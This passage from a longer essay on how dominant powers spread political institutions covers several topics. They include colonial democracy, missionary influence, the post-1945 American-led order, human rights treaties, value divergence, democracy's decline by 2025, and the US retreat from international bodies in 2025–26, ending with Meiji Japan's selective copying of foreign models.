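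*Democratic colonies and modern democracy*, a post on the Danish blog Punditokraterne, reports on a related study of 75 former colonies. Of the 39 that had been democratic before independence, 30 (77 per cent) are democracies today, compared with 7 (19 per cent) of the other 36. British and Dutch authorities were much more likely than others to have introduced genuine democracy. But colonial officials could hold free elections more easily in places without a guerrilla war or a dangerous ethnic conflict, and some of those places might have become democratic anyway.

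The British advantage also shrank. Lee and Paine (2019), in *British colonialism and democracy*, find that former British colonies were considerably more democratic than other countries just after independence, but that the difference had largely disappeared after the Cold War. A lasting cultural or institutional superiority would not produce this pattern. Lee and Paine think Britain more consistently made competitive elections a condition of independence, which gave its colonies a head start without changing their societies deeply. The gap then narrowed as many of the new democracies faltered during the Cold War, when the superpowers competed for clients, and as international pressure for democracy later helped bring down dictatorships in countries that other powers had ruled.

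In the accepted draft of his 2012 article, the sociologist Robert Woodberry compares average democracy scores from 1950 to 1994 on a scale from 0 to 100. After he allowed for geography, religion and the share of Europeans, former British colonies scored almost 14 points higher than former colonies of Catholic powers such as France and Spain. The average includes some of the years when this lead was shrinking, so the gap may have been larger just after independence.

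If Lee and Paine are right, Britain held mass elections in many colonies mainly because it was leaving. An AI-dominant state might never expect to leave, and in that case it would have less reason to hold such elections.

### Missionaries as a rival explanation

*The Missionary Roots of Liberal Democracy* (Woodberry, 2012) gives Protestant missionaries much of the credit for democracy outside Europe. They wanted ordinary people to read the Bible in their own languages, so they opened schools and printed cheaply. Other religious groups copied them to compete. In India, the East India Company could not easily suppress missionary presses after 1813 without trouble in Parliament. It also needed the cooperation of Hindu and Muslim elites, so it could hardly stop them from printing and organising in reply. By Woodberry's account, many leaders of the Indian National Congress came out of organisations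 that began as reactions to the missions.

He tested the argument on 142 countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania. He measured missions by the number of years a country had been exposed to them, the number of Protestant missionaries per 10,000 people in 1923, and the estimated share of people Christians had reached by 1900. With these measures added, his statistical model explained 45 per cent of the variation in democracy, up from 34 per cent, and the British advantage disappeared. The link between direct rule and democracy that Matthew Lange had found also disappeared when the analysis was limited to British colonies.

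Catholic missions did not predict democracy, although Catholic and Protestant missionaries tended to go to the same countries. This is some evidence that missionaries did not simply choose promising places. Woodberry also used instrumental variables, such as latitude and being landlocked, which affected how easily missionaries could reach a country or survive there. This method works only if these features had no other effect on democracy that his model left out, which is hard to believe for latitude because it also affects farming and trade.

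The statistical result has not held up well. Nikolova and Polansky (2020), in *Conversionary Protestants Do Not Cause Democracy*, repeated the analysis with 26 other measures of democracy and averaged the scores over a longer period. They found no significant relationship between Protestant missions and democracy. Woodberry himself had tried one alternative measure, with scores up to 2007, and found much the same pattern, so his result seems to depend heavily on the measure and period used. Angell and Harden (2018), in *Missionaries, Mechanisms, and Democracy*, gave more support to his overall finding but only limited support to the three routes he proposed: printing, education and civil society. Missionaries clearly built schools and presses in many colonies, but the claim that they explain about half of the variation in democracy outside the West is much less secure.

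### Tracing democracies to Britain and America

Kevin Narizny's *Anglo-American Primacy and the Global Spread of Democracy* (2012) credits British and American power with spreading democracy. Britain and then the United States have been on the winning side of every great contest for international leadership since the early eighteenth century. Narizny argues that they used this position to shape their colonies, conquests and clients, and that they defeated rivals whose victory would have been ruinous for democracy.

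He traces the world's democracies back to the points at which British or American power affected their political development. Jamaica's democracy would trace back to Britain through colonial rule, and Japan's to the United States through military occupation. A country such as France, which had its own democratic tradition, is included because British and American armies helped to free it from Germany in 1944.

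Tracing today's democracies back to Britain or America leaves out countries with similar ties that turned out differently. Burma and Zimbabwe were also under British rule, and Iran's monarchy was an American client. Since Britain and America have had dealings with nearly every country, a researcher can find a link to one of them for almost any democracy without knowing whether it would have become one anyway. The method also has trouble telling whether a country was pressured into democracy, copied it, or gained it through a local struggle that used British institutions for its own purposes. Narizny's point about defeated rivals is stronger, because a German victory in 1945 would probably have ended democracy in most of Europe.

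*Shared Cultural Ancestry Predicts the Global Diffusion of Democracy* (Kyritsis, Matthews and colleagues, 2022) offers a statistical counterpart that includes countries that did not become democracies, using data on 221 modern and historical nations over as much as 200 years. Nations with related languages and, more recently, related religions had more similar democratic outcomes, especially in the last fifty years. This supports the idea that political institutions follow cultural ties, but it does not show that a dominant power introduced those institutions, since related nations may also copy each other.

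### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan became independent in August 1947 with nearly the same constitution. Each used an amended version of the Government of India Act 1935 until it could write its own constitution. They also divided one civil service and one army between them.

India's 1950 constitution gave every adult the vote. About 173 million people registered for the first general election, in 1951–52. Indira Gandhi jailed her opponents and censored the press under emergency powers in 1975, but she called an election in 1977, lost it and left office. India's record has worsened since, and in 2021 the V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research body that rates governments, reclassified it as an "electoral autocracy", partly because of pressure on journalists and critics. Even so, the ruling party lost its parliamentary majority at the 2024 election and had to govern with allies.

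Pakistan adopted its first constitution nine years after independence. In 1953 its governor-general dismissed a prime minister whose budget the assembly had just passed, and in 1954 he dissolved the assembly. The army took power in 1958. The country held its first direct national election only in 1970, and when a party from East Pakistan won a majority, the army refused to let it govern. East Pakistan became independent as Bangladesh after the war that followed. No prime minister of Pakistan has completed a five-year term.

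Maya Tudor's *The Promise of Power* (2013) attributes much of the contrast between India and Pakistan to the parties that took power. Congress had spent decades building branches across India and had governed most of the provinces from 1937 to 1939. The Muslim League, which led the campaign for Pakistan, had been strongest in areas that stayed in India, so many of its leaders arrived in the new country without local supporters. Pakistan also had a large army relative to its revenue and was at war with India over Kashmir within months of independence. Officials and soldiers from West Pakistan had a further reason to fear elections, because most Pakistanis lived in the east.

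The historian Ayesha Jalal stresses in *Democracy and Authoritarianism in South Asia* (1995) that India and Pakistan inherited the colonial state's powers of control along with a parliament. Pakistan's early governors-general behaved much as viceroys had. India kept similar powers in its constitution, including detention without trial and the central government's right to take over a state's government, and Indira Gandhi used both.

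## The American-led order after 1945 and the spread of liberal norms

Britain spread parliaments mostly in countries it governed. The United States had few colonies, and after 1945 it worked mainly through organisations and treaties that other governments could choose to join. In occupied Japan, however, American officials drafted the new constitution, and in western Germany, German politicians wrote one that needed the occupying powers' approval.

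### The institutions of the 1940s

Delegates from 44 countries met at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, in July 1944 to plan the post-war economy. They founded the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries that cannot pay their foreign bills, and the World Bank, which at first financed reconstruction. Members fixed their currencies to the dollar, and the United States promised to exchange other governments' dollars for gold at $35 an ounce. Votes in both bodies depend largely on how much a country contributes. The most important IMF decisions need 85 per cent of the votes, and the United States still has about a sixth, so it can block them on its own.

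The United Nations Charter, which fifty states signed in San Francisco in June 1945, gave each member one vote in the General Assembly. It also gave the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China permanent seats and a veto in the Security Council, which can authorise sanctions and force.

In 1947, 23 countries signed the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). Its central rule, most-favoured-nation treatment, requires a member that lowers a tariff for one member to lower it for all, with exceptions for arrangements such as free-trade areas. The founders also planned an International Trade Organization, but the US Congress would not approve it. GATT therefore governed trade provisionally until the World Trade Organization (WTO) opened in 1995 with a stronger system for settling disputes.

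The Marshall Plan sent about $13 billion in American aid to Western Europe between 1948 and 1952. Washington asked the recipients to draw up a joint recovery programme and to lower trade barriers among themselves. The economists J. Bradford DeLong and Barry Eichengreen later argued that the aid was too small to explain much of Europe's recovery through extra investment. They thought it did more by encouraging governments to stabilise their finances and free their markets.

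In 1949 the United States, Canada and ten European countries founded NATO and promised to treat an attack on one as an attack on all. Portugal, then a dictatorship, was among the founders. Separate treaties later covered Japan, South Korea and other Asian allies.

The General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in December 1948 by 48 votes to none, with the Soviet bloc, Saudi Arabia and South Africa abstaining. Eleanor Roosevelt of the United States chaired the commission that drafted it, but Peng Chun Chang of China and Charles Malik of Lebanon shaped much of the text. Hansa Mehta of India persuaded her colleagues to write "all human beings" instead of "all men". Latin American delegates pressed for rights to work, health and education, none of which appear in the US Constitution. The declaration was not legally binding, but two treaties of 1966 turned most of it into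 obligations for the states that ratified them.

### Why other states consented

In Ikenberry's theory, weaker states fear that the winner of a great war will dominate or abandon them, and if they resist, the winner must spend heavily on coercion. He argues in *After Victory* (2001) that the winner can avoid this by joining institutions that restrain everyone, itself included. Weaker states accept its leadership in return. The winner gives up some of what it could take immediately, but it gains an order that costs less to enforce and may go on serving its interests after its power has declined.

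The promise of restraint has to be credible, and Ikenberry thinks a democracy can make it so more easily than a dictatorship can, because foreigners can follow its debates, lobby its legislature and see a change of policy coming. American conduct sometimes fits his account well. In 2003, for example, President George W. Bush dropped tariffs on steel after the WTO ruled against them and the European Union threatened to retaliate.

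At other times the United States ignored the limits it had accepted. President Nixon stopped exchanging dollars for gold in 1971 without consulting the IMF. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by arming rebels in Nicaragua and mining its harbours. The United States rejected the judgment and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. It also supported dictators such as Mobutu Sese Seko in Zaire, Suharto in Indonesia and Augusto Pinochet in Chile. Chase-Dunn and Zhai argue that after decolonisation powerful states kept control of poorer ones through debt, aid and foreign investment.

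These cases make it hard to call the whole order liberal. They weaken Ikenberry's claim less for Western Europe, where governments often asked for a larger American role than Washington had planned. The Norwegian historian Geir Lundestad called the result an "empire by invitation". But those governments also feared the Soviet Union, so their consent does not show how much American self-restraint mattered. The bargain also depended on the American need for bases, markets and allied troops. A state whose AI supplied equivalents of all these would gain much less by accepting limits on its power.

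### Treaties and constitutions

Liberal norms spread almost everywhere on paper. Every member of the United Nations except the United States has ratified the Convention on the Rights of the Child (1989). More than 170 states belong to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966), including North Korea, which joined in 1981. The United States did not ratify the covenant until 1992, and it declared that people could not enforce the covenant's rights directly in American courts.

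*World Society and the Nation-State* (1997), by the sociologist John Meyer and his colleagues, tries to explain why such different countries adopt the same institutions and policies. They imagine that explorers discover an unknown society on an island. Experts and international organisations would soon arrive, and the island would acquire a constitution, a census, a school system, ministries and official commitments to equal rights, whether or not these suited its circumstances. They argue that governments adopt this standard model because other governments, professionals and their own educated citizens expect it of a proper state. They also expect a wide gap between policy and practice, which they call decoupling, as when a poor country copies a law on compulsory schooling long before it can pay the teachers.

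The spread of women's suffrage gives their theory some support. Francisco Ramirez, Yasemin Soysal and Suzanne Shanahan studied 133 countries from 1890 to 1990 and found that domestic conditions, such as the strength of women's movements, mattered more for early adopters. Later adopters gave women the vote largely because it had become normal elsewhere.

If Meyer and colleagues are right, the model no longer needs an American sponsor. They say less about where it came from. Kevin Narizny, who traces democracies back to British and American power, would credit the model to the states that won the wars. The universities, foundations and agencies that spread it also relied heavily on American money, which makes culture and power hard to separate.

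In *The Declining Influence of the United States Constitution* (2012), David Law and Mila Versteeg looked for American influence more directly by comparing the rights in the world's constitutions from 1946 to 2006 with those in the American one. The resemblance weakened from the 1980s. By 2006, the constitutions of other democracies were, on average, less like the American one than they had been just after the Second World War.

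The US Constitution is old and very hard to amend. It contains no explicit guarantee of women's equality, apart from the right to vote, and no right to education, but it protects gun ownership, which very few other constitutions do. Law and Versteeg found no single constitution that had replaced it as a model, although Canada's Charter of 1982 influenced some other common-law countries. The American practice of letting judges strike down laws did spread, and most constitutions now allow it, but many countries gave this power to a special constitutional court, as Austria and Germany had done, instead of to ordinary judges. Constitutional rights in general kept spreading even as the American list of rights became a less popular model.

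### Whether treaties change conduct

In *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002), the legal scholar Oona Hathaway compared 166 countries' ratification of human rights treaties with their records on genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's political representation. States that had ratified a treaty often behaved no better than similar states that had not, and in some cases worse. She suggested that ratification lets a government express support for a norm and earn some credit abroad, while weak monitoring means it faces few consequences for violating the treaty.

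The political scientist James Vreeland later offered another reason why torture and ratification might go together. Dictatorships that allow several parties face more open opposition, and they torture some of their opponents. Those parties also press the government to sign the Convention against Torture. One-party dictatorships may need less torture and face less pressure to sign because people are too frightened to challenge them. In that case, ratification would not cause the torture.

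Beth Simmons argues in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009) that treaties work mainly inside the countries that ratify them. A treaty can put an issue before parliament, give lawyers an argument in court and encourage citizens to organise. Japan, one of her cases, passed an equal employment law in 1985 as it prepared to ratify the United Nations convention on discrimination against women. She finds the largest effects in countries that are partly democratic or in political transition, because most rights are already secure in stable democracies and people in harsh dictatorships cannot safely use the treaty.

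Hathaway and Simmons therefore disagree less than they seem to, since an average over all countries can hide an effect in some of them. Part of the remaining dispute is about measurement. Christopher Fariss argued in 2014 that monitors had become stricter over the decades as they gained better information and counted more kinds of abuse, so unadjusted scores based on their reports would miss real improvement. After adjusting for the changing standards, he found that respect for physical safety had improved since the 1980s and that states that had ratified the torture convention tended to behave better than others. His correction depends on assumptions about how the standards changed, and it cannot show that the treaty caused the difference.

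A government that wants to be able to torture can still sign a treaty against it. The effect Simmons describes also requires courts and citizens with some freedom to act, so treaties probably have the least effect in the most repressive states, where people most need them.

### What people believe

Laws could converge without people's values doing so. The World Values Survey has asked people about family, religion, work and morality since 1981. In the 76 countries it surveyed at least twice, it had questioned 406,185 people by 2022. National averages moved further apart on 27 of the 40 values questions asked in every round.

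Countries diverged modestly across all forty questions, with a standardised effect of 0.17, but the divergence was large on some. The standard deviation of national averages, which measures how widely countries differ, grew by 141 per cent on whether homosexuality can be justified, 61 per cent on euthanasia and 42 per cent on the importance of obedience in children. Between each country's first and last surveys, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality fell from 39 to 18 per cent in Australia and rose from 32 to 49 per cent in Pakistan.

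The gap grew mostly between rich Western countries and the rest, and much of the growth came from Western opinion changing faster. Between about 2000 and the latest survey, Canada's average score for the justifiability of homosexuality, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.49 to 0.74, while Hong Kong's rose from 0.29 to 0.44. Both became more tolerant, but the gap between them grew by half. In 1945 no Western government would have included gay rights among the values it hoped to spread, so these figures partly compare other countries with a West whose own values had changed.

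The divergence also slowed. Among 33 countries surveyed in the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s, it increased significantly after the 1990s but not between the 2000s and 2010s. Many of the questions concern private life, so they are only indirect evidence about elections or free speech. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* reports a different survey, which asked 25,422 people in 90 societies about 150 everyday norms. Rules about ordinary behaviour can therefore relax in many places while opinions on sexuality and obedience diverge.

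Wealth was the strongest predictor of which countries held similar values, but geography became more important over time. Neighbouring countries grew more alike even as the world's regions diverged. South Korea and Singapore, for example, now have more similar values than New Zealand and the Netherlands do. This counts against the expectation that trade and prosperity would make all countries share American or European values.

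### Democracy at the end of 2025

The V-Dem Institute counted 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) gives a range of 74 to 95 for the number of democracies because some countries are close to the dividing line. Fifty years earlier there were 36 democracies, and the number peaked at 95 in 2016.

The decline looks much worse when V-Dem weights countries by population. Its liberal democracy index covers civil liberties and checks on the executive as well as elections. The score for the average country is back to its 1995 level, 10 per cent below its 2012 peak, while the score for the average person is back to its 1978 level, 30 per cent below its 2003 peak. V-Dem counts 74 per cent of people as living under autocracy, up from 50 per cent in 2005.

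India accounts for much of that increase. If V-Dem still classed it as a democracy, the share of people living in autocracies would be about 56 per cent. Both ways of counting are reasonable, but the claim that the world has lost nearly all its democratic gains since the 1970s does not hold for the average country. V-Dem also weights countries by economic output, and by that measure democracy is at its lowest level in more than fifty years.

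V-Dem relies on thousands of experts, whose standards might also change. Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued in 2024 that more objective indicators, such as how often incumbents lose elections, showed little worldwide decline in democracy over the previous decade. Those indicators can miss pressure on judges and journalists, where Nord and colleagues find much of the decline. They report that freedom of expression worsened in 44 countries over ten years and improved in 11.

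The United States is now part of this decline. For the first time in more than fifty years, V-Dem does not rate it a liberal democracy, although it still rates it an electoral democracy. The score for Congress's checks on the president fell by a third in 2025 alone, while the scores for elections remained stable. Countries that admire American institutions today may therefore copy a different system from the one earlier countries admired.

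### The American retreat of 2025–26

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Donald Trump ordered a 90-day pause in new foreign development aid, describing the aid system as "in many cases antithetical to American values". In March, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the government was cancelling 83 per cent of the programmes of USAID, the main American aid agency. The agency stopped running foreign aid in July, and the State Department took over what remained. That month the department told embassies to avoid commenting on the fairness of foreign elections unless American interests clearly required it.

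The government also left international bodies. By January 2026 it had withdrawn support from the World Health Organization, the UN Human Rights Council and UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency (*U.S. will exit dozens of international organizations*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). It was paying only for the parts of the United Nations it approved of. On 7 January Trump signed *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (Federal Register, 2026), a memorandum directing his government to leave 66 more organisations.

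Several of the 66 existed to promote liberal institutions, including the International Institute for Democracy and Electoral Assistance, the UN Democracy Fund, the Freedom Online Coalition and the Venice Commission, which advises governments on constitutional law. Others dealt with climate, trade or women's rights, and one dealt with cotton. Thirty-one were UN bodies, and the memorandum defines withdrawal from these as ending participation or funding as far as the law permits. The United States remained in the United Nations itself and did not seem ready to leave, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump Said at the UN Was Important* (2026).

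Rubio gave an ideological reason for the withdrawals. MercoPress' *Trump orders US out of 66 “wasteful” international organizations* (2026) quotes him as saying that many of the bodies served a project rooted in "the discredited fantasy of the 'End of History'", a reference to Francis Fukuyama's 1989 argument that liberal democracy had no serious rival left. But the government stayed in standard-setting bodies where it competes with China, such as the International Telecommunication Union, to keep its influence over technical rules even as it gave up much of the effort to spread political ones.

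In September 2026 the United States left GRECO, a European body that monitors corruption. Only Russia and Belarus had left it before (Lee, 2026, *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel*).

*American hegemony at a critical juncture, lessons from history's great powers* (Patel, Hansmeyer and colleagues, 2025) lists three things a hegemon needs: the capacity to make rules, the will to lead and enforce them, and followers who consent. In 2026 the United States still had the capacity but had lost much of the will. Its retreat is an early test of which parts of the order can continue without its support.

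### Trade rules after American support

In *After Hegemony* (1984), the political scientist Robert Keohane argued that international rules can outlast the dominance of the state that created them. Keeping an existing agreement is easier than negotiating a new one, and governments value the information and predictability that an agreement provides. His theory applies best to rules that directly benefit most members.

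Trade fits this description. The WTO's *Global Trade Outlook* (2026) estimates that members still conducted about 72 per cent of world trade on most-favoured-nation terms in early 2026, compared with 80 per cent in 2024 according to a WTO text on the website eTrade for all. The fall overstates how much trade now takes place outside WTO rules, because it partly reflects the growing use of free-trade agreements, which the rules allow, as well as American tariffs. The United States buys only about 13 per cent of the world's imports, and most other countries have not followed it in raising tariffs against everyone.

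Poorer countries have a particular interest in preserving the rules. Their share of world trade rose from 23 per cent in 1995 to 45 per cent in 2024, according to the Mail & Guardian's *WTO caught between flexibility and predictability, says chief economist* (2026). UNCTAD's *Global Trade Update* (2026) notes that many of them have no other reliable legal framework for trading with one another.

Other governments have also repaired some of the damage themselves, which shows that trade rules can remain in use without American support and come to reflect American preferences less. The WTO's appeals body stopped working in 2019 because the United States had blocked new appointments. The European Union, China, Brazil, Japan and others agreed to settle appeals among themselves through arbitration. When the United States abandoned the Trans-Pacific Partnership in 2017, the other eleven signatories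 kept most of the agreement. They suspended about twenty provisions, many of which American negotiators had wanted, and later admitted Britain.

However, the WTO's members are struggling to write new rules. In a March 2026 report on reform, the US Trade Representative asked them to reconsider the most-favoured-nation principle. Nandi's *Ahead of WTO's 14th ministerial meet, USTR pushes rethink in MFN norm* reports that the European Union had also raised questions about it. The 166 members failed to agree on a reform package in Yaoundé, Cameroon, that month, according to The Straits Times' *WTO says global trade system at critical juncture, urges reform*. They resumed talks in Geneva, but in late October Trade β Blog's *WTO REFORM* (2026) still described the prospects of agreement as poor.

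Restrictions were also increasing before these talks failed. According to a WTO monitoring report, tariffs and other import measures introduced since 2009 and still in force covered 19.7 per cent of world imports in October 2025, up from 12.6 per cent a year earlier. The WTO's economists estimate that replacing the organisation entirely with free-trade agreements would lower world output in 2050 by 6.9 per cent. The WTO has an obvious interest in that conclusion, and such models depend heavily on their assumptions. But even a much smaller loss would give exporters a reason to lobby for the existing rules.

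### Democracy promotion after American money

Fewer governments have reason to support democracy promotion than open trade. If Brazil raises a tariff on Indian goods, India can retaliate, and Brazilian exporters will complain. But if a president closes a newspaper, other countries lose little, and the people who lose most may not be able to complain safely. A government that tolerates election monitors or foreign grants to journalists may be helping its opponents, so it has reason to welcome the end of both.

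Many of the organisations that do this work also depend on annual grants. The Los Angeles Times reports that independent organisations have closed many projects since the cuts to USAID. European governments could replace some of the money, but several were cutting their own aid. Britain, for example, announced in 2025 that it would reduce aid from 0.5 to 0.3 per cent of national income by 2027.

Democracy depends less on American support than democracy promotion does. Canada, Costa Rica and Botswana do not rely on USAID to hold elections. Institutions in which the United States had little or no part, such as the European Court of Human Rights, will also continue. More than 120 countries have joined the International Criminal Court, although the United States never ratified its treaty and has imposed sanctions on some of its officials. The most vulnerable countries are probably those with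 weak courts and newspapers, where Simmons found that outside commitments could make the most difference.

International scrutiny may also weaken if other governments follow the American example. The UN Human Rights Council reviews every member state's human rights record every four or five years, and even severe dictatorships normally send a delegation. The United States skipped its review in November 2025. The council rescheduled it for 10 November 2026, when the United States was set to become the first country to refuse the process entirely, according to ABC News' *The US to become first nation to fully shun a UN Human Rights Council review* (2026). Under the council's rules, the review cannot go ahead without the country concerned.

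## Coercion, reward and emulation compared

In 2025 the United States cut its aid to, and diplomatic pressure on, countries that had also copied its institutions for reasons of their own. How those countries' politics change depends on which of aid, pressure and emulation had shaped them. Political scientists have tried for decades to separate the effects of the three.

### How a policy crosses a border

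Between 1980 and 2000 the share of countries that were democracies rose from under 30 per cent to almost 60 per cent, and many governments sold state companies and opened their markets to foreign capital. Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006), in their *Introduction* to four studies of these reforms, compare the possibility that each government decided for itself with four kinds of outside influence: coercion, competition, learning and emulation.

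Simmons and colleagues count force, threats and payments, such as loans with conditions attached, as coercion. It helps to treat rewards separately, because a government that turns down a reward is no worse off than before, whereas one that defies a threat may face invasion or lose access to a payment network. The distinction blurs when a state threatens to stop aid that another already relies on. Governments also welcome some conditions. Simmons and colleagues cite James Vreeland's argument that governments often borrow from the IMF because they want an outsider to impose conditions on them.

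Competition needs no powerful state. If Malaysia makes investment easier for foreign companies, Thailand may follow for fear of losing factories. Learning happens when a government changes its mind about what works after seeing results elsewhere. Simmons and colleagues reserve "emulation" for copying without good evidence of success, for instance because respected experts or culturally similar countries favour a policy. The word is also used more broadly to include learning.

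Each kind of influence should produce a different pattern of policy adoption. If the IMF coerces governments, those that depend most on its loans should adopt the policies it favours. If governments are competing, they should adopt the policies of their closest trade rivals. If they are learning from each other, they should adopt a policy after it has visibly succeeded elsewhere.

The four studies found different influences. Developing countries signed treaties to protect foreign investors mainly when their competitors had done so, and a shared language or colonial past made no difference. Governments that cut public employment paid attention to evidence that smaller public sectors helped growth and discounted evidence that larger ones did. Democracy spread between neighbours because democratic groups in one country could help reformers in the next. Simmons and colleagues conclude that competition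 affected market reforms more than it affected democracy. This is plausible, since companies may move factories to avoid a tax but will rarely do so because a government has cancelled an election.

Countries can also copy a dominant economy's rules without being ordered to. *Hegemonic Globalization* (Broner, Martin and colleagues, 2025) models a world where countries prefer different laws and regulations but trade more with countries whose rules resemble their own. The larger the hegemon, the more a country gains by matching its rules. Under this model, exporters have a reason to copy product standards or commercial law, but little reason to copy a bill of rights.

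### Soft power and the beliefs of elites

The American political scientist Joseph Nye introduced the term "soft power" in 1990. He later defined it as the ability to get what you want "through attraction rather than coercion or payments", and thought it came from a country's culture, its political values and a foreign policy that others consider legitimate.

Critics object that attraction is hard to measure. Counts of foreign students or film exports show what a country has to offer, but a student from Shanghai may choose Stanford because it leads to a better salary. A foreign government that cooperates may do so out of attraction or fear. Benjamin Goldsmith and Yusaku Horiuchi (2012) looked for a direct effect of foreign public opinion on policy and found that countries whose publics thought better of American foreign policy sent more troops to the war in Iraq. They found no such effect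 on votes at the United Nations, which few voters follow.

Ikenberry and Kupchan (1990), in *Socialization and hegemonic power*, focus more on leaders than on the public. They argue that hegemons rule partly by changing what foreign elites believe. An official who shares the hegemon's ideas will act on them even when nobody is paying or watching him. They expect this to happen mostly after wars and crises, when the old leaders have lost authority, and usually after the hegemon has used its material power to pressure a state into changing its policy.

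"Socialization and Hegemonic Power" argues that a dominant state can secure obedience by changing what foreign leaders believe, as well as through threats and rewards. Its cases include American diplomacy after the two world wars and British rule in India and Egypt. Belief is difficult to observe in such cases, because a minister who needs American aid will praise American ideas whether or not he accepts them. India also shows that shared beliefs do not guarantee obedience. Many leaders of the Indian National Congress had absorbed British ideas about representative government and used them to argue that Britain should leave.

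### How foreigners saw America and China in 2025–26

Opinion polls are the most common measure of attraction. In the ten high-income countries that the Pew Research Center surveys regularly, the median share with a favourable view of the United States fell from 51 per cent in spring 2024 to 35 per cent a year later, while the share for China rose from 23 to 32 per cent. The Alliance of Democracies surveyed about 110,000 people in 100 countries for its Democracy Perception Index, published in May 2025, which subtracts negative views of a country from positive ones. America's score fell from +22 to −5 in a year, while China's was +14. In a poll that the European Council on Foreign Relations published in January 2026, fewer than one in five EU citizens described the United States as an ally that shared their interests and values, while more called it a necessary partner.

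A fall of 16 points in one year is too fast to reflect a change in what people value. Opinion of America also recovered quickly when Joe Biden replaced Donald Trump in 2021, so these polls largely measure reactions to a president and his policies. People can also think better of China without wanting one-party rule. In a 2023 Pew survey of 24 countries, a median of 77 per cent thought representative democracy was a good system of government.

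### Why waves follow victories

Victory increases a hegemon's capacity to coerce, its wealth and its prestige all at once, so a burst of imitation after a war does not by itself show whether fear, money or admiration caused it. A French minister who favoured parliamentary government and freer trade in 1947 might have had any of these motives, since American troops occupied part of neighbouring Germany, Washington was preparing to offer aid, and the war had discredited dictatorship.

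In *From Shocks to Waves* (2014), the political scientist Seva Gunitsky argues that abrupt shifts of power among the leading states, which he calls hegemonic shocks, produced the twentieth century's waves of democracy, fascism and communism. His book *Aftershocks* (2017) describes four shocks: the First World War, the Great Depression, the Second World War and the Soviet collapse. After each one, the rising power could impose its regime more easily, reward more clients and attract more imitators.

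The success of powerful states spread both free and unfree regimes, through a varying mix of coercion, reward and emulation. After 1918 the new states of central Europe wrote democratic constitutions, partly because democracies had just defeated the German and Austro-Hungarian empires. In the 1930s the Depression discredited American capitalism while Germany recovered, and governments as far away as Brazil borrowed from fascism. After 1945 Soviet troops installed communist governments in Eastern Europe, while American aid favoured democracy in Western Europe. When the Soviet Union fell, African dictators lost a patron.

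*Robustness Checks*, Gunitsky's statistical supplement, gives estimates for 1900 to 2000 on the Polity scale, which runs from −10 (full autocracy) to 10 (full democracy). In one model, when the American share of the leading states' power grew by ten percentage points in a year, other countries' scores were about 0.11 points higher the next year. They were about 0.45 points lower after the same growth in the Soviet share. For Nazi Germany the drop was 0.6 points, but it was statistically significant only when Gunitsky averaged the change in power over five years.

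These effects are small and probably less certain than reported. The American estimate uses more than 7,000 observations, one for each country in each year, but the change in American power in a given year is the same for every country. The effective sample is therefore closer to a hundred years, or even to four shocks. Measuring power also does not show whether coercion, reward or emulation produced the effects, so Gunitsky relies on historical cases for that.

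Reviewers have raised other doubts. In *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 22* (2019), by Hyde, Edelstein and colleagues, David Edelstein points out that domestic change can cause a shock as well as follow from one, as when the Soviet Union's internal disintegration helped end the Cold War. Kyle Lascurettes notes that Germany never overtook the United States in the 1930s, so governments were responding to how well Germany's regime seemed to perform. Some waves also begin without a shift among the great powers. Gunitsky's own *Democratic Waves in Historical Perspective* (2018) sorts thirteen waves and attributes some to links between countries.

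Many of the new regimes did not last. Hegre (2014), in *Why does Democratization Occur in Waves?*, dates the reverse waves to 1920–1935 and 1945 to about 1970. Gunitsky attributes these failures to "democratic overstretch". For a short time, the pressure to democratise is strong enough to affect countries with deep ethnic or class conflicts and no experience of elections. When it fades, the conflicts remain, and some of these democracies fail. The other waves receded too. Most fascist governments fell with Germany, but the dictatorships in Spain and Portugal, which had domestic roots, lasted until the 1970s.

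### Democratic and authoritarian hegemons since 1820

Gunitsky's theory concerns sudden changes in power. Boix (2011), in *Democracy, Development, and the International System*, asks what difference the dominant powers' own politics make over longer periods. Richer countries tend to be more democratic, and Boix uses data on sovereign countries from 1820 to 2000 to test whether growth led to democracy equally often under different great powers.

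The effect of economic growth on democracy has varied with the international order. Until 1848 Russia, Austria and Prussia, the members of the Holy Alliance, put down liberal revolts in Europe, and growth did not make countries more democratic. Boix classes 1918–32 and 1991–2000 as democratic orders because he counts every great power in those years as a democracy. His estimates imply that in those periods a country whose income had doubled scored about 0.12 points higher ten years later on a democracy scale from 0 to 1. The gain was about half as large from 1849 to 1917, when alliances cut across political systems, and from 1933 to 1990, when democracies and dictatorships mostly opposed each other.

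Soviet occupation lowered a country's democracy score by almost 0.2 points. Countries allied with the United States had more transitions to democracy and fewer democratic breakdowns, but during the Cold War they were no less likely than other countries to see democracy break down. Boix attributes this to Washington's fear that elections in poor and divided countries could bring revolutionaries to power who would side with Moscow. It therefore backed dictators there and supported democracy in richer countries such as South Korea. If he is right, a hegemon without rivals is freer to act on its political preferences, whatever they are.

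This part of the evidence is thin, because there have been only two democratic orders. One of them fits his theory badly, since Hegre's first reverse wave began in 1920, and Italy, Poland and Portugal lost their democracies in the following decade. Alliances are also not random, and the United States may have chosen allies that were already likely to become democratic.

### Copying without foreign rule: Meiji Japan

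One way around the inference problem is to study a country that copied foreign institutions while not under foreign rule. Japan did this after a new government took power in the name of the Meiji emperor in 1868. From 1871 to 1873, the government sent some of its most senior ministers around the United States and Europe to study factories, schools, courts and parliaments.

The Japanese chose from several models. They patterned their navy on Britain's and their army on France's, then switched the army to German methods after Prussia defeated France. In 1881 the minister Ōkuma Shigenobu proposed a parliamentary government like Britain's, and his colleagues forced him out. Another minister, Itō Hirobumi, went to Berlin and Vienna to study constitutions that left more power with the monarch. Under the constitution of 1889, an elected house voted on laws and the budget, but ministers answered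 to the emperor, and only about one person in a hundred could vote.

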